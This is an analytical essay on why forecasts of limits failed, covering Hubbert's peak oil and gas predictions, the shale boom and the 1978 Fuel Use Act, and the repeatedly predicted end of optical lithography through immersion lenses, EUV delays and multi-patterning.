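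Oil regions also tend to decline more slowly than they grow. Peebles cites Adam Brandt's study of 139 regions, where output typically rose 7.8 percent a year before the peak and fell 2.6 percent a year afterwards. Hubbert partly foresaw this. In 1956, producers recovered about a third of the oil in a field, and he expected better recovery methods to slow the decline without delaying the peak much.

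### How shale oil became recoverable

By 2008, US crude oil output had fallen to 4.95 million barrels a day, about half its 1970 level. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2009) reported that output was on course to rise 6.4 percent in 2009, the largest yearly gain since 1970. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018, averaging 10.96 million barrels a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019). EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives 13.7 million for 2025 and forecasts 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027. Output in 2025 was 42 percent above the 1970 peak and about twelve times what Hubbert's larger total implies for that year.

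Most of the new oil comes from rock that earlier producers could not use. In a conventional field, oil flows through connected pores in the rock towards a vertical well. In shale and similar rock, the pores connect so poorly that the oil, known as tight oil, hardly moves. Drillers now turn the well sideways to follow the oil-bearing layer, which exposes far more rock to each well. They then pump in liquid at high pressure to crack the rock (hydraulic fracturing), and add sand to hold the cracks open so that the oil can escape. Tight oil made up around 60 percent of US crude production in 2018, according to Enerdata's *US crude oil production increased by 17% in 2018*.

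The oil had been there all along, but Hubbert's total left it out because his estimates covered only oil "producible by methods now in use". AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, from an association of petroleum geologists, defends him because he forecast a peak based on the discovery rate and technology of the time. That is a fair reading of his 1956 paper, but it makes the forecast conditional on technology not changing, and Hubbert projected the curve a century ahead.

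In the same paper, Hubbert also showed how technology could change the curve. Oil output in Illinois peaked soon after 1905 and then declined for decades, because geologists had found the fields they could detect from the surface. In 1937, companies began to search with the seismograph, which uses sound waves to map buried rock, and output reached a second, much higher peak in 1940. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew a curve with only one peak for the country as a whole.

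Blair Fix, on the blog Economics from the Top Down, argues that Hubbert knew about the shale and left it out because nobody could extract the oil profitably. Hubbert did list a trillion barrels of US shale oil separately, but mostly for Colorado, where the rock holds solid organic matter that producers must heat to turn into oil. Tight oil is already liquid, and in the early years of the boom it came mainly from the Bakken formation in North Dakota and the Eagle Ford in Texas. Hubbert's shale oil estimate is therefore of little use for judging how much oil would become recoverable through fracturing.

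US companies were routinely fracturing conventional wells by 1956, though Fix describes the technique as still experimental then. They began using it on a large scale in tight rock, together with horizontal drilling, about five decades later, and it took another ten years to lift output past the 1970 record. Someone who relied on Hubbert's ceiling in 1970 would have forecast output well for almost 40 years and very badly after that.

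Tight oil is not especially cheap to produce. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) cites a survey of oil executives in which break-even prices averaged $63 and $69 a barrel for the two largest basins in the Permian, the main tight-oil region. US crude averaged $65 in 2025, so a typical new well there roughly covered its costs. Fix adds that shale companies had earned little from the boom by 2020, so their investors paid for some of the extra oil.

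Peebles tested whether a bell curve could still describe US output after shale. He fitted several versions to data from 1859 to 2016 and ranked them by a score that penalises extra parameters. Hubbert's single symmetrical curve fitted worst. The best version had one curve for conventional oil, which fell more slowly than it rose, and another for tight oil. But nobody could have drawn the second curve in 1956, or even in 2000, because its size depends on techniques that producers had not yet widely combined in tight rock.

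The revised totals may also be too low. Peebles's models gave totals of 261 to 283 billion barrels, and by 2016 the country had produced more than three quarters of the higher figure. It has since produced roughly 39 billion barrels more, over half of what remained under that estimate, and output is still growing. Total production is now around 250 billion barrels, a quarter more than Hubbert's 200 billion.

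### World forecasts

Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and forecast that output would peak at 34 million barrels a day in about 2000. Oil & Gas Journal reports that in 1969 he raised the total to 2,100 billion barrels, which again put the peak in 2000 but at 103 million barrels a day. A later version, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, moved the peak to about 1995 and raised it to 40 billion barrels a year, or 110 million a day. The date moved by only five years while peak output tripled, so these forecasts would have been much less useful for planning refineries or pipelines than their steady dates suggest.

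In 1998, the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère argued in *Scientific American* that conventional oil production would begin to fall before 2010. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes named Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005, as the date of peak world oil production. Richard Duncan, an electrical engineer, predicted that falling oil output would return people to living as hunter-gatherers.

Smil replies that world oil extraction set new records almost every year. It fell only in 2007 and 2009, and in 2018 it was nearly 14 percent above its 2005 level. In 2006, Smil argued that conventional oil would become a smaller part of the energy supply, but that large volumes of oil, from both old and new kinds of sources, would stay on the market for decades. That forecast has held up far better than Deffeyes's date for the peak.

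Defenders of peak oil reasonably answer that many of the forecasts were about conventional oil. *Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil* (Hallock, Wu and colleagues, 2014) compared a model started in 2002 with what had happened since. The model covered 46 countries that together produced 99 percent of the world's crude. In each country, output grew to meet demand until producers had extracted 50 or 60 percent of the recoverable oil, and then declined. The model's 36 scenarios combined three estimates of total recoverable oil (from 1.9 to 3.9 trillion barrels), two rates of demand growth, two starting points for the decline and three limits on how fast output could rise. World output peaked anywhere from 2004 to 2053, depending on the scenario.

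The scenarios with the lowest total, 1.9 trillion barrels, generally came closest to actual output from 2002 to 2012, while those with larger totals were far too high. Conventional output had begun to decline in 2005, the year Deffeyes had predicted. Oil prices rose steeply until mid-2008, so weak demand can't explain why conventional output did not grow in those years. This is the best evidence that the geologists had identified a real constraint.

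Adding 100 billion barrels to the total in this model delayed the peak by less than two years, for the same reason as in Hubbert's US curves. If output peaks at the halfway point, about 50 billion of those barrels come out before the peak. The countries in the model produced about 26 billion barrels in 2008, so 50 billion would last 1.9 years.

How much the decline matters depends on what counts as conventional oil. The narrower of Hallock and colleagues' two definitions excludes very heavy oil, oil from polar regions other than northern Alaska, and oil from water more than 500 metres deep. By their figures, the excluded oil made up about a tenth of the crude these countries produced in 2008, and its share was growing. Buyers don't care whether oil comes from deep or shallow water. If forecasters exclude each new source from the category they are forecasting, production in that category can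 peak on schedule while the total oil supply keeps growing.

The same problem limits what we can conclude from the model about later years. When tight oil becomes available, companies may invest in it and drill less for conventional oil, so conventional output falls regardless of how much is left. Fix reports that one low-total scenario stayed within 2 percent of actual output for nearly 20 years, but says the real test is still to come. That scenario projects that conventional output will fall to its 1960 level by 2040.

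Conventional oil did become more expensive to produce. In a talk summarised by the Center on Global Energy Policy, the energy analyst Steven Kopits estimated that the industry spent $1.5 trillion developing oil and gas between 1998 and 2005 and added 8.6 million barrels a day of crude. Over the following years it spent about $2.5 trillion on conventional crude alone, and output fell by 1 million barrels a day. Some of that money went into replacing output from ageing fields, which the net figure doesn't show, but the return was clearly much worse. All the growth in world oil supply over those years, 5.8 million barrels a day, came from unconventional sources.

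Economists had long objected to treating the total amount of recoverable oil as fixed. Morris Adelman of MIT argued that nobody knows how much oil the ground holds and that the amount hardly matters, because companies will stop extracting it when the next barrel costs more than it earns. On this view, reserves are an inventory that companies refill by investing, which is how the US Geological Survey now describes copper reserves. The energy analyst Michael Lynch added that the estimated totals used to draw the curves kept rising, and that forecasters responded by moving the date of the peak instead of questioning the method.

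Reserve statistics support both of them. Peebles cites a finding that 89 percent of the additions to US proved reserves between 1978 and 1990 came from higher estimates for fields that companies had already found. But investment does not always replenish reserves quickly. Oil prices rose steeply during the 1970s, yet US output outside Alaska kept falling for decades. Adelman argues that high prices will bring a response if there is a profitable way to get more oil, but his argument does not establish how long the response will take. In the United States, it did not come until companies began producing oil from shale on a large scale.

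The 2026 disruption to oil supply is not evidence for either side of the peak oil debate. Conflict in the Middle East has restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the EIA estimates that producers in the region had shut in 10.9 million barrels a day at the worst point, in May. That oil is still in the ground, and output has been recovering as exports resume.

### Natural gas and the 1978 Fuel Use Act

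Hubbert first estimated the US gas total from the oil total. He estimated that 97.5 billion of the country's 150 billion barrels of oil were still to be produced. Proved reserves held 7,500 cubic feet of gas per barrel of oil, which implied another 730 trillion cubic feet of gas. The ratio in production at the time was only 4,200, which implied 410 trillion. Adding the 130 trillion already produced gave a total of 860 or 540 trillion. He thought the higher figure was more reliable, and it nearly matched the geologist Wallace Pratt's estimate of 850 trillion, so he adopted Pratt's number. From that total, he predicted that output would peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year.

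He later raised the total to about 1,050 trillion cubic feet and forecast a peak of 18 trillion a year in 1975. The date looked right for a long time, because US gas output reached a high of nearly 22 trillion cubic feet in 1973 and did not pass it until 2011. Federal price controls on gas sold across state lines encouraged use and discouraged drilling. When pipelines cut deliveries to some customers in the mid-1970s, the shortage seemed to confirm that gas was running out, but because of the price controls it was weak evidence of how much gas was left.

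Congress responded in October 1978 with the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act. The law barred new power plants and large industrial boilers from using oil or natural gas as their main fuel unless they obtained an exemption. It also let the Department of Energy impose the same ban on existing plants. Congress wanted to save gas for homes and other users who had no good alternative, and to move power generation to coal and nuclear energy. In an economic analysis of the law, *The Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978*, Gordon (1979) called the belief that large boilers should not burn oil or gas one of the "articles of faith" of energy policy.

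The law was also due to restrict the use of gas in existing utility boilers from 1990. Utilities surveyed for the General Accounting Office's *Off-Gas Provisions of the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act* (1981) strongly opposed this, partly because replacing their gas-fired plants would cost so much.

Demand for gas fell in the early 1980s, and instead of the expected shortage, suppliers had a surplus for most of the decade. Utilities meanwhile built mostly coal and nuclear plants for round-the-clock power. The law was only part of the reason, since utilities had planned many of these plants before 1978. But it kept a cheap fuel from some of the customers most able to use it, and it probably made the surplus worse by reducing demand.

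U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-42* (1987) repealed the ban on new gas-fired plants in May 1987. The report on the bill, House of Representatives' *Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978 amendments* (1987), forecast savings from lower regulatory costs and from letting customers choose the cheapest fuel. The ban had lasted less than nine years, but power plants run for decades, so utilities and their customers were still paying for the coal and nuclear plants of that period long after the repeal.

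The repeal came about 20 years before the shale boom, so the law failed well before new technology raised the ceiling. It failed because Congress had treated a shortage caused partly by price controls as a lasting limit on supply.

*M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* reports that officials in the late 1970s used Hubbert's forecasts to deny subsidies to companies exploring for oil in the United States, on the grounds that too little was left to find. A government that acts on such a forecast discourages the drilling that could prove it wrong. Acting on the Geological Survey's estimate would also have caused harm, because the country would have planned for plentiful domestic oil just as its output began a decline of almost 40 years.

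Horizontal drilling and fracturing later raised US gas output, as they did oil output, and it is now more than twice the peak of 18 trillion cubic feet a year that Hubbert forecast for 1975. Gas generates 40 percent of the country's electricity. EIA expects exports of liquefied gas to average 18 billion cubic feet a day in 2026, or about 6.6 trillion over the year. That is nearly half the peak US gas output that Hubbert predicted in a separate forecast in 1956.

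## The predicted end of optical lithography

Hubbert assumed the extraction methods of 1956 in his oil totals. In the late 1970s, engineers made a similar assumption about optical lithography, which prints chip patterns with visible or ultraviolet light. They took a correct formula from optics, put in values from the machines they knew, and concluded that light could not print features smaller than about 1.4 microns (1,400 nanometres). Thirty years later, machines using ultraviolet light could print features of 37 nanometres in a single exposure.

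Rebecca Henderson of MIT investigated this failure in a study published in 1995. She spent two years on fieldwork among the companies that made the printing machines and interviewed more than a hundred people. She also collected the costs and sales of every development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. She conducted the interviews in 1987 and 1988, when the industry already knew that the early forecasts had failed, so hindsight may have affected people's memories. Henderson checked their accounts against company records where she could and sent draft histories to the interviewees for correction.

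### How experts arrived at 1.44 microns

The smallest feature that a machine can print follows the Rayleigh formula:

*smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The numerical aperture, the "NA" in ASML's High NA machines, measures the width of the cone of light. The factor k depends on lens quality, the resist (the light-sensitive coating) and much of the rest of the process.

Factories in the late 1970s printed with light of 436 nanometres. Experts put k at about 1.0 and believed that apertures could not go much above 0.167, which gave

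*1.0 × 436 ÷ 0.167 ≈ 2,600 nanometres, or 2.6 microns*

They also thought it would be hard to use light with a wavelength below about 240 nanometres. At that wavelength the formula gives

*1.0 × 240 ÷ 0.167 ≈ 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 microns*

(Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", but that name belongs to light of 365 nanometres, for which the same values give 2.2 microns.)

The aperture of 0.167 came largely from a rule about focus. A lens projects a sharp image only within a narrow range of heights, and engineers call this range the depth of focus. If the range is too narrow, bumps on the wafer blur the pattern. Henderson gives the formula as

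*depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²*

Doubling the aperture halves the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With k at 1.0, this means that

*0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)² = 3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The wavelength cancels, leaving a numerical aperture of 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. Under this rule, a larger aperture was useless at any wavelength. Chipmakers could print finer features only with shorter waves, and once they reached 240 nanometres they would have to switch to X-rays or electron beams.

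The design of the leading machines implied nearly the same limit. From 1974 to 1980, most factories used machines that scanned the image of the mask across the wafer with curved mirrors. Burn Lin (2007), in *Marching of the microlithography horses*, puts the highest aperture for such mirrors at 0.18. Two separate arguments therefore led to a limit of about 0.17, which probably made it look more certain than it was.

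A counterexample already existed. According to Lin, a lithographer at TSMC, Canon introduced a machine with an aperture of 0.31 in 1975. It used glass lenses instead of mirrors and printed a square of only 10 millimetres at a time, moving the wafer between prints. Henderson dates the first machines of this type, known as steppers, to 1978, and says it only became clear in 1980 that chipmakers would accept them.

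### How the limit moved

Steppers made larger apertures practical because the lens had to cover only a small part of the wafer. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the market in the early 1980s and improved lens design so much that their Western rivals took years to catch up.

To benefit much from larger apertures, chipmakers had to accept a shallower depth of focus. They put increasing effort into managing focus, and by the early 1990s the leading factories could work with a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature, which by the same algebra allows an aperture of 0.5. Better resists, tighter process control and more precise alignment also lowered k to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 under more controlled conditions.

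The table puts these later values into the formulas and keeps the wavelength at 240 nanometres.

| Assumptions | k | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature (microns) | Depth of focus (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 | 4.3 |
| Larger aperture | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Larger aperture, production process | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Larger aperture, best process | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

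The limit fell sixfold without any change in the wavelength, the term experts had treated as the real barrier. A larger aperture contributed a factor of three and a smaller k a factor of two. The larger aperture also left chipmakers with one ninth of the old margin for keeping wafers in focus. With the best aperture and k, even the old 436-nanometre light could print 0.44-micron features, less than a third of the supposed limit for 240-nanometre light.

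Factories passed the forecast limit within about ten years. Lin writes that most chip production in 1987 used steppers that could print a half-pitch of 0.75 microns. (The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern.)

Henderson also explains why engineers took current performance for an absolute limit. They had spent years making small improvements to one basic design, and their assumptions about lenses, resists and customers became so familiar that they stopped noticing them. The figure of 0.167 depended on a design that was about to go out of use and on what customers wanted at the time, but it looked like a constant of optics.

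Henderson adds that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, nobody would have discovered the mistake. Historians could have pointed to the Rayleigh formula and concluded that optical lithography had reached its natural limit. Such a forecast can also come true because companies believe it and stop investing in the old technology.

The evidence that the assumed values changed is strong, but it is harder to establish from interviews a decade later what engineers were thinking when they chose them. Some may have known that 0.167 described the machines of the time but had no better number.

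### The money spent on replacements

Companies began investing in X-ray and electron-beam lithography before 1970. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-rays, according to Henderson.

X-rays have far shorter wavelengths than ultraviolet light, but printing with them at production speed requires a very strong source. The leading candidate was a ring in which magnets bend the path of fast electrons so that they emit X-rays. The *Physics Today* article *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography* (1991) reports that these rings cost $20–25 million each in Japan. IBM spent about $100 million on a facility in New York State to house one. A Japanese consortium of 13 companies had a budget of $100 million, 70 percent of it from the government, and the US Defense Department was paying $32.5 million for a ring at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

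The masks were a harder problem to solve than the rings. No lens could focus X-rays with a wavelength of about 1 nanometre, so the pattern on the mask had to be as small as the pattern on the chip. The pattern on an optical mask could be four or five times larger than the one on the chip, which made it much easier to produce accurately. The X-ray mask was also a thin membrane that sat 20 microns or less above the wafer, where a large speck of dirt could damage it.

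Lesoine and Leavey (1998), in *IBM advanced lithography facility*, report that after the facility's first five years of operation, IBM had used X-rays to print 175-nanometre features on test memory chips, with about as many working bits as on chips printed with light. But IBM's first two X-ray machines had processed only 4 wafers an hour, compared with the 30 to 50 that optical machines could process in 1991. Lesoine and Leavey, who both worked on the programme, still considered X-rays the most likely successor to light.

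Electron beams could print fine lines from the start. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, dates the first electron-beam lines narrower than 100 nanometres to 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature to 1963. But the beams were too slow for mass production. They write a pattern point by point, and packing more electrons into a beam to speed up the writing is hard because electrons repel one another. In 2002, electron-beam machines still processed only a few wafers an hour.

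Adner and Kapoor (2016) re-examined Henderson's case in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, a study of ten generations of lithography machines introduced between 1972 and 2009. They attribute the failure of X-rays largely to problems with the technology itself, and only partly to progress in optics. The two causes reinforced each other. As optics improved, X-ray machines had to print finer features to be worth buying. The first machines had to reach 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 their successors had to reach 0.1 microns, which required far better masks.

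Not all of this money was wasted, because a company that depended on ever-finer chips had good reason to insure itself against the end of optical lithography, even if it thought the forecast was probably wrong. But the size and length of IBM's programme suggest that the company expected to need X-rays. It was still preparing to use them in production about twenty years after the first confident forecasts.

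### From 1 micron to immersion lenses

Other accounts confirm that experts in the 1970s expected optical lithography to end early, but the accounts give different limits. Lin quotes a 1975 paper by Herriott that put the practical limit at more than 5 microns, probably for an older method that used no lens. *Lasers in lithography* (Hardin, 1997) says the general belief in the 1970s was that the limit was 1.25 microns, and the *Physics Today* article gives about 1 micron. By 1997, Intel was selling processors with features of 0.25 microns, and experts had lowered their predicted limits.

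In 1987, Lin wrote that a resolution of 0.18 microns was "not impossible". This bold forecast allowed for improvements in both wavelength and k, but it assumed that the depth of focus chipmakers needed would stay the same. Lin later admitted that it had been too pessimistic because he had not foreseen a new way of polishing wafers flat between layers. Flatter wafers reduced the required depth of focus from 650 nanometres to less than 200.

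Intel co-founder Gordon Moore gave the same limit of 0.18 microns in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). He saw no way for conventional optics to go further, though he acknowledged that "some of us said this about the one micron level". He thought the new obstacle was more fundamental, because almost every material absorbs light at the wavelengths that finer features would require.

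The US industry's 1997 roadmap had deep ultraviolet lithography ending in 2001, at 150 nanometres. Fourteen months later, according to *Optical lithography to 2000 and beyond* (Burggraaf, 1999), a project of the industry consortium SEMATECH had extended its expected life to 100 nanometres, and to 70 for some layers. Part of the improvement came from masks that deliberately differ from the pattern the chipmaker wants. Engineers can alter the shapes on the mask to compensate for the way light rounds off corners. They can also vary the mask's thickness so that stray light waves cancel at the edges of a feature. IBM researchers had proposed these phase-shifting masks in 1980, but the idea attracted little attention for about a decade.

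The table compares the forecasts with the roughly 37 nanometres that optical machines eventually reached in a single exposure.

| Forecast | Predicted limit (nanometres) | Multiple of 37 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Herriott, 1975 | 5,000 | 135 |
| Experts in Henderson's study, late 1970s | 1,440 | 39 |
| Lin, 1987 | 180 | 4.9 |
| Moore, 1995 | 180 | 4.9 |
| US industry roadmap, 1997 | 150 | 4.1 |

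All of these forecasts were too pessimistic. The later ones came closer mainly because there was less room left for improvement.

*FAB Expectations* (2008), from SPIE, the professional society for optics, repeats a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away.

Passing the predicted limits made lithography machines much more expensive. According to Moore, a machine cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, while the number of wafers it processed per hour had hardly changed. Wafers had grown to 16 times the area, so the machine price per unit of area printed per hour rose about 60-fold. But features shrank from about 10 microns to 0.18, so roughly 3,000 times as many fit in each square centimetre. The machine cost per feature therefore fell to about a fiftieth of its 1968 level, before allowing for the extra layers in newer chips.

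By 2002, lenses were approaching a genuine physical limit. Numerical aperture is the sine of the angle at the edge of the cone of light, multiplied by the refractive index of the material between lens and wafer. The refractive index measures how much a material slows light. It is almost exactly 1 for air, and a sine can't exceed 1, so no lens working in air can have an aperture above 1. Lin (2006), in *Optical lithography*, considered an aperture of 0.93 already difficult and expensive, and raising it to 0.99 would have improved resolution by only 6 percent.

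In *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, Levinson (2002) expected that "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced", chipmakers would need a new technology for the 45-nanometre generation. This was a much better forecast than earlier ones because Levinson stated the condition on which it depended.

The invention was to fill the gap with water. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 for 193-nanometre light, so a lens that would have an aperture of 0.93 in air can reach 1.34. Equivalently, the light's wavelength shortens to 134 nanometres in water (193 ÷ 1.44), which is shorter than that of the 157-nanometre light the industry had been developing as the next step.

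Immersion was also easier to adopt. The frequency of light stays the same in water, so chipmakers could keep the same lasers and the same basic materials for masks and resists. Light of 157 nanometres required new mask and resist materials, and machines with almost no oxygen or water vapour inside. Optics & Photonics News' *A roadmap for optical lithography* reports that the industry preferred 157 nanometres from 1997 to 2003, then abandoned it because of problems with materials and the cost of growing the crystals.

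Water caused new problems, including bubbles, stains and loose particles. In Lin's tests, a special scanning route helped reduce defects to an average of 4.8 per wafer, but the machine processed about 15 percent fewer wafers. The book chapter *32 nm* records that an immersion machine suitable for production, with an aperture of 1.2, shipped in early 2006, four years after Levinson's article. Adner and Kapoor count immersion among the generations that took off almost immediately.

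Water left little room for further improvement. The sine of the angle was already about 0.95, and k can't fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. With an aperture of 1.35, the formula gives

*0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres*

which is close to the 37 nanometres that SPIE gives as the practical limit. To print finer patterns, chipmakers had to use several exposures per layer, because EUV was not ready.

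### Whether physics was a poor guide

Despite the many failed forecasts, the Rayleigh formula is a good guide to the limits of optical lithography when it is given the true physical limits. With 240-nanometre light in air, the lowest possible k of 0.25 and the highest possible aperture of 1 give a smallest feature of 60 nanometres. The forecast of 1.44 microns was 24 times as large because it used engineering values for the aperture, which added a factor of six, and for k, which added a factor of four. With 193-nanometre light in water, the physical limits give a smallest feature of 33.5 nanometres, and the machines came within about 10 percent of it.

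Experts in the 1970s had at least some of the knowledge they needed for this calculation, since microscope makers already used immersion lenses with large apertures. The difficulty was in applying these optics to mass production. As Lin points out, a lithography lens has to cover a much larger area than a microscope does, work at high speed, and leave the wafer free of defects.

However, the physical limit would have been a poor forecast for the 1980s. According to SPIE, features shrink to about 0.7 times their previous size every two years. At that rate, shrinking them by a factor of 24 takes about 18 years. A chipmaker choosing machines for 1980 needed to know what lens makers could deliver by then, and 0.167 was a reasonable answer. The mistake was using the same value to predict where the technology would end.

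Engineers have not always overcome engineering limits. Three of the ten lithography generations that Adner and Kapoor studied, those using X-rays, electron beams and 157-nanometre light, never came into wide use. No law of physics ruled them out, but the masks, the speed or the crystals never became good enough at an acceptable price. Conventional optics had an advantage because lens makers, resist chemists and chipmakers could each improve a different term in the formula, and chipmakers already had factories full of equipment that would benefit.

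Sceptics also misjudged some of the replacements. In 2005, Pease called it irrational to keep pursuing EUV because it still performed worse than optical lithography. He argued that a new technology had to be ten times better to displace an old one. He was right that EUV would not replace optical lithography within ten years, but chipmakers now depend on EUV.

Hutcheson (2026), in *Are there no more wavelengths?*, reports that participants at lithography's main conference wondered whether EUV was the last wavelength, which he says would effectively mean the end of Moore's law. The history of 193-nanometre light gives reason to doubt that the end would come quickly. Lin once put its limit at 130 nanometres, using an aperture of 0.65 and a k of 0.44. Larger apertures, immersion in water and a lower k lowered the limit to 37 nanometres at the same wavelength.

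## Multi-patterning as a substitute for new machines

The limit of about 36 nanometres for 193-nanometre light in water applies to a single exposure. Evenly spaced lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens has to catch at least two of them, because stripes appear on the wafer only where two beams overlap. At the finest possible spacing, the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, and the half-pitch is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture. If the lines are any closer together, one beam misses the lens and the wafer receives even light with no pattern, which is why k in the Rayleigh formula can't fall below 0.25.

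Chipmakers came close to this limit. Bouchoms, Engelen and colleagues (2009), in *Extending single-exposure patterning towards 38-nm half-pitch using 1.35 NA immersion*, aimed for a half-pitch of 38 nanometres. The industry's roadmap, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Lithography* (2011), put the practical limit at 40 nanometres, which means one line every 80 nanometres. Yet by then manufacturers were making flash memory with a 32-nanometre half-pitch, using the same light and lenses.

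They could do this because the limit restricts only how close together the lines in one image can be. A fab can still place a second image between the lines of the first, or make lines narrower after printing them.

### Printing between the lines

The simplest kind of multi-patterning divides one layer between two masks. Suppose a layer needs a line every 64 nanometres. Each mask carries every other line, so its lines are 128 nanometres apart and easy to print. The fab then works through four steps:

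1. It prints the first mask and etches the lines into a hard film on the wafer, which preserves them.
2. It coats the wafer with fresh resist.
3. It prints the second mask, shifted by 64 nanometres, so that the new lines fall midway between the old ones.
4. It etches the combined pattern into the chip.

The difficulty is aligning the second image with the first. If the second image lands 3 nanometres too far to the right, every second gap is 3 nanometres too wide and the others are 3 nanometres too narrow. The ITRS roadmap allowed lines and gaps to vary by at most 12 percent of the half-pitch, which is less than 4 nanometres here.

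A second method needs only one critical exposure, because a thin film does the rest of the work:

1. The fab prints lines 80 nanometres apart and trims them to a width of 20.
2. It deposits a film 20 nanometres thick over the tops and sides of the lines.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
4. It removes the original lines.

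Two thin walls, called spacers, now stand where there was one line, so the distance from one wall to the next is 40 nanometres. If the fab repeats the process using these walls as the starting lines, the distance falls to 20 nanometres. Engineers call doing this once self-aligned double patterning and doing it twice self-aligned quadruple patterning. "Self-aligned" means that the walls form in the right place without a second mask.

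All the walls have the same width and run in parallel, so designers have to use very regular layouts. The fab also needs at least one more exposure to cut the walls where the circuit requires a break. The 2011 ITRS listed no known optical method for half-pitches below 11 nanometres, about a quarter of the single-exposure limit.

### EUV's missed dates

Chipmakers used multi-patterning while they waited for EUV. In March 2001, Intel expected EUV manufacturing machines by 2005. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, Jos Benschop, who started the company's EUV programme, once forecast volume production in 2006. Microprocessor Report (2003) put mass production in 2009, and the 2011 roadmap put it in 2013 or 2014. TSMC (2019) says it began volume production with the industry's first commercial EUV process in the second quarter of 2019.

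| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2001 | Manufacturing machines by 2005 | 2013 | 4 years | 12 years |
| Microprocessor Report, 2003 | Mass production in 2009 | 2019 | 6 years | 16 years |
| ITRS, 2011 | Volume production in 2013–14 | 2019 | 2–3 years | 8 years |

Each wait turned out to be about three times as long as forecast, even in 2011, when several manufacturers already had trial machines.

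The light source was the main cause of EUV's delay. Chipmakers wanted a 250-watt source before they put EUV into production. In 2016, the machines in use had 80-watt sources, printed 75 wafers an hour and were available only 70 to 80 percent of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. ASML eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and Hofman reports that customers began to invest heavily in 2018.

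Meanwhile, chipmakers used 193-nanometre light with multi-patterning for the 16, 14 and 10-nanometre generations. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process didn't use EUV either, and by October 2019 it had been in volume production for more than a year. In *Forecasting Optical Lithography* (Flagello), an engineer at ASML's competitor Nikon writes that "nobody predicted" that factories would print features a twentieth the size of the wavelength, or about 10 nanometres.

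### What the extra steps cost

ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm process with immersion machines and 9 with EUV. ASML sells EUV machines, so it had an interest in the comparison, but nobody in the industry seems to have disputed that the difference was large. Each extra exposure also requires more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, so wafers spend longer in the fab. The two masks for a divided layer together cost about 1.5 times as much as a single mask, according to the 2011 roadmap's estimate.

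Extra steps also reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. For illustration, if 25 extra steps each ruin 0.5 percent of the chips, 88 percent survive. If each ruins 1 percent, only 78 percent do.

Multi-patterning was the cheaper choice for many layers, even once EUV worked. Mark Phillips of Intel told Semiconductor Engineering in 2016 that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three ordinary masks, plus other process steps, to be worth its cost. A layer that needed only two masks was therefore cheaper to make on the older machines.

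Experts disagreed about how far the old machines could go. In eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, ASML's president, Martin Van den Brink, warned that without EUV, some 7 nm layers might need 13 passes through an immersion machine. Mark Bohr of Intel thought 7 nm was "doable" without EUV. TSMC's first 7 nm process, made without EUV, only partly supports Bohr, because companies use "7 nm" for different processes and Intel later planned to use EUV for its own.

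Intel had trouble with multi-patterning on its previous process, which it called 10 nm. From 1999 to 2011, Intel began production on a new process every two years. Its 14 nm process followed in 2014, and it planned to ship 10 nm chips in the second half of 2016. That date moved to 2017, then 2018, then 2019 (Shilov 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*). Intel blamed low yields. It had packed the transistors very densely, and some features needed as many as six exposures.

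TSMC was producing its DUV-only 7 nm chips in volume by 2018, so multi-patterning did not make the three-year delay unavoidable. Intel seems to have tried to increase density too much in one step. But the risk of delay grows with the number of exposures, and a company can't know in advance how long it will take to raise yield.

### SMIC's chips without EUV

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from buying EUV machines, so it has had to take multi-patterning further than its competitors. It was shipping 7 nm-class chips by 2022. In late 2023, the second version of its process let Huawei return to making its own phone processors.

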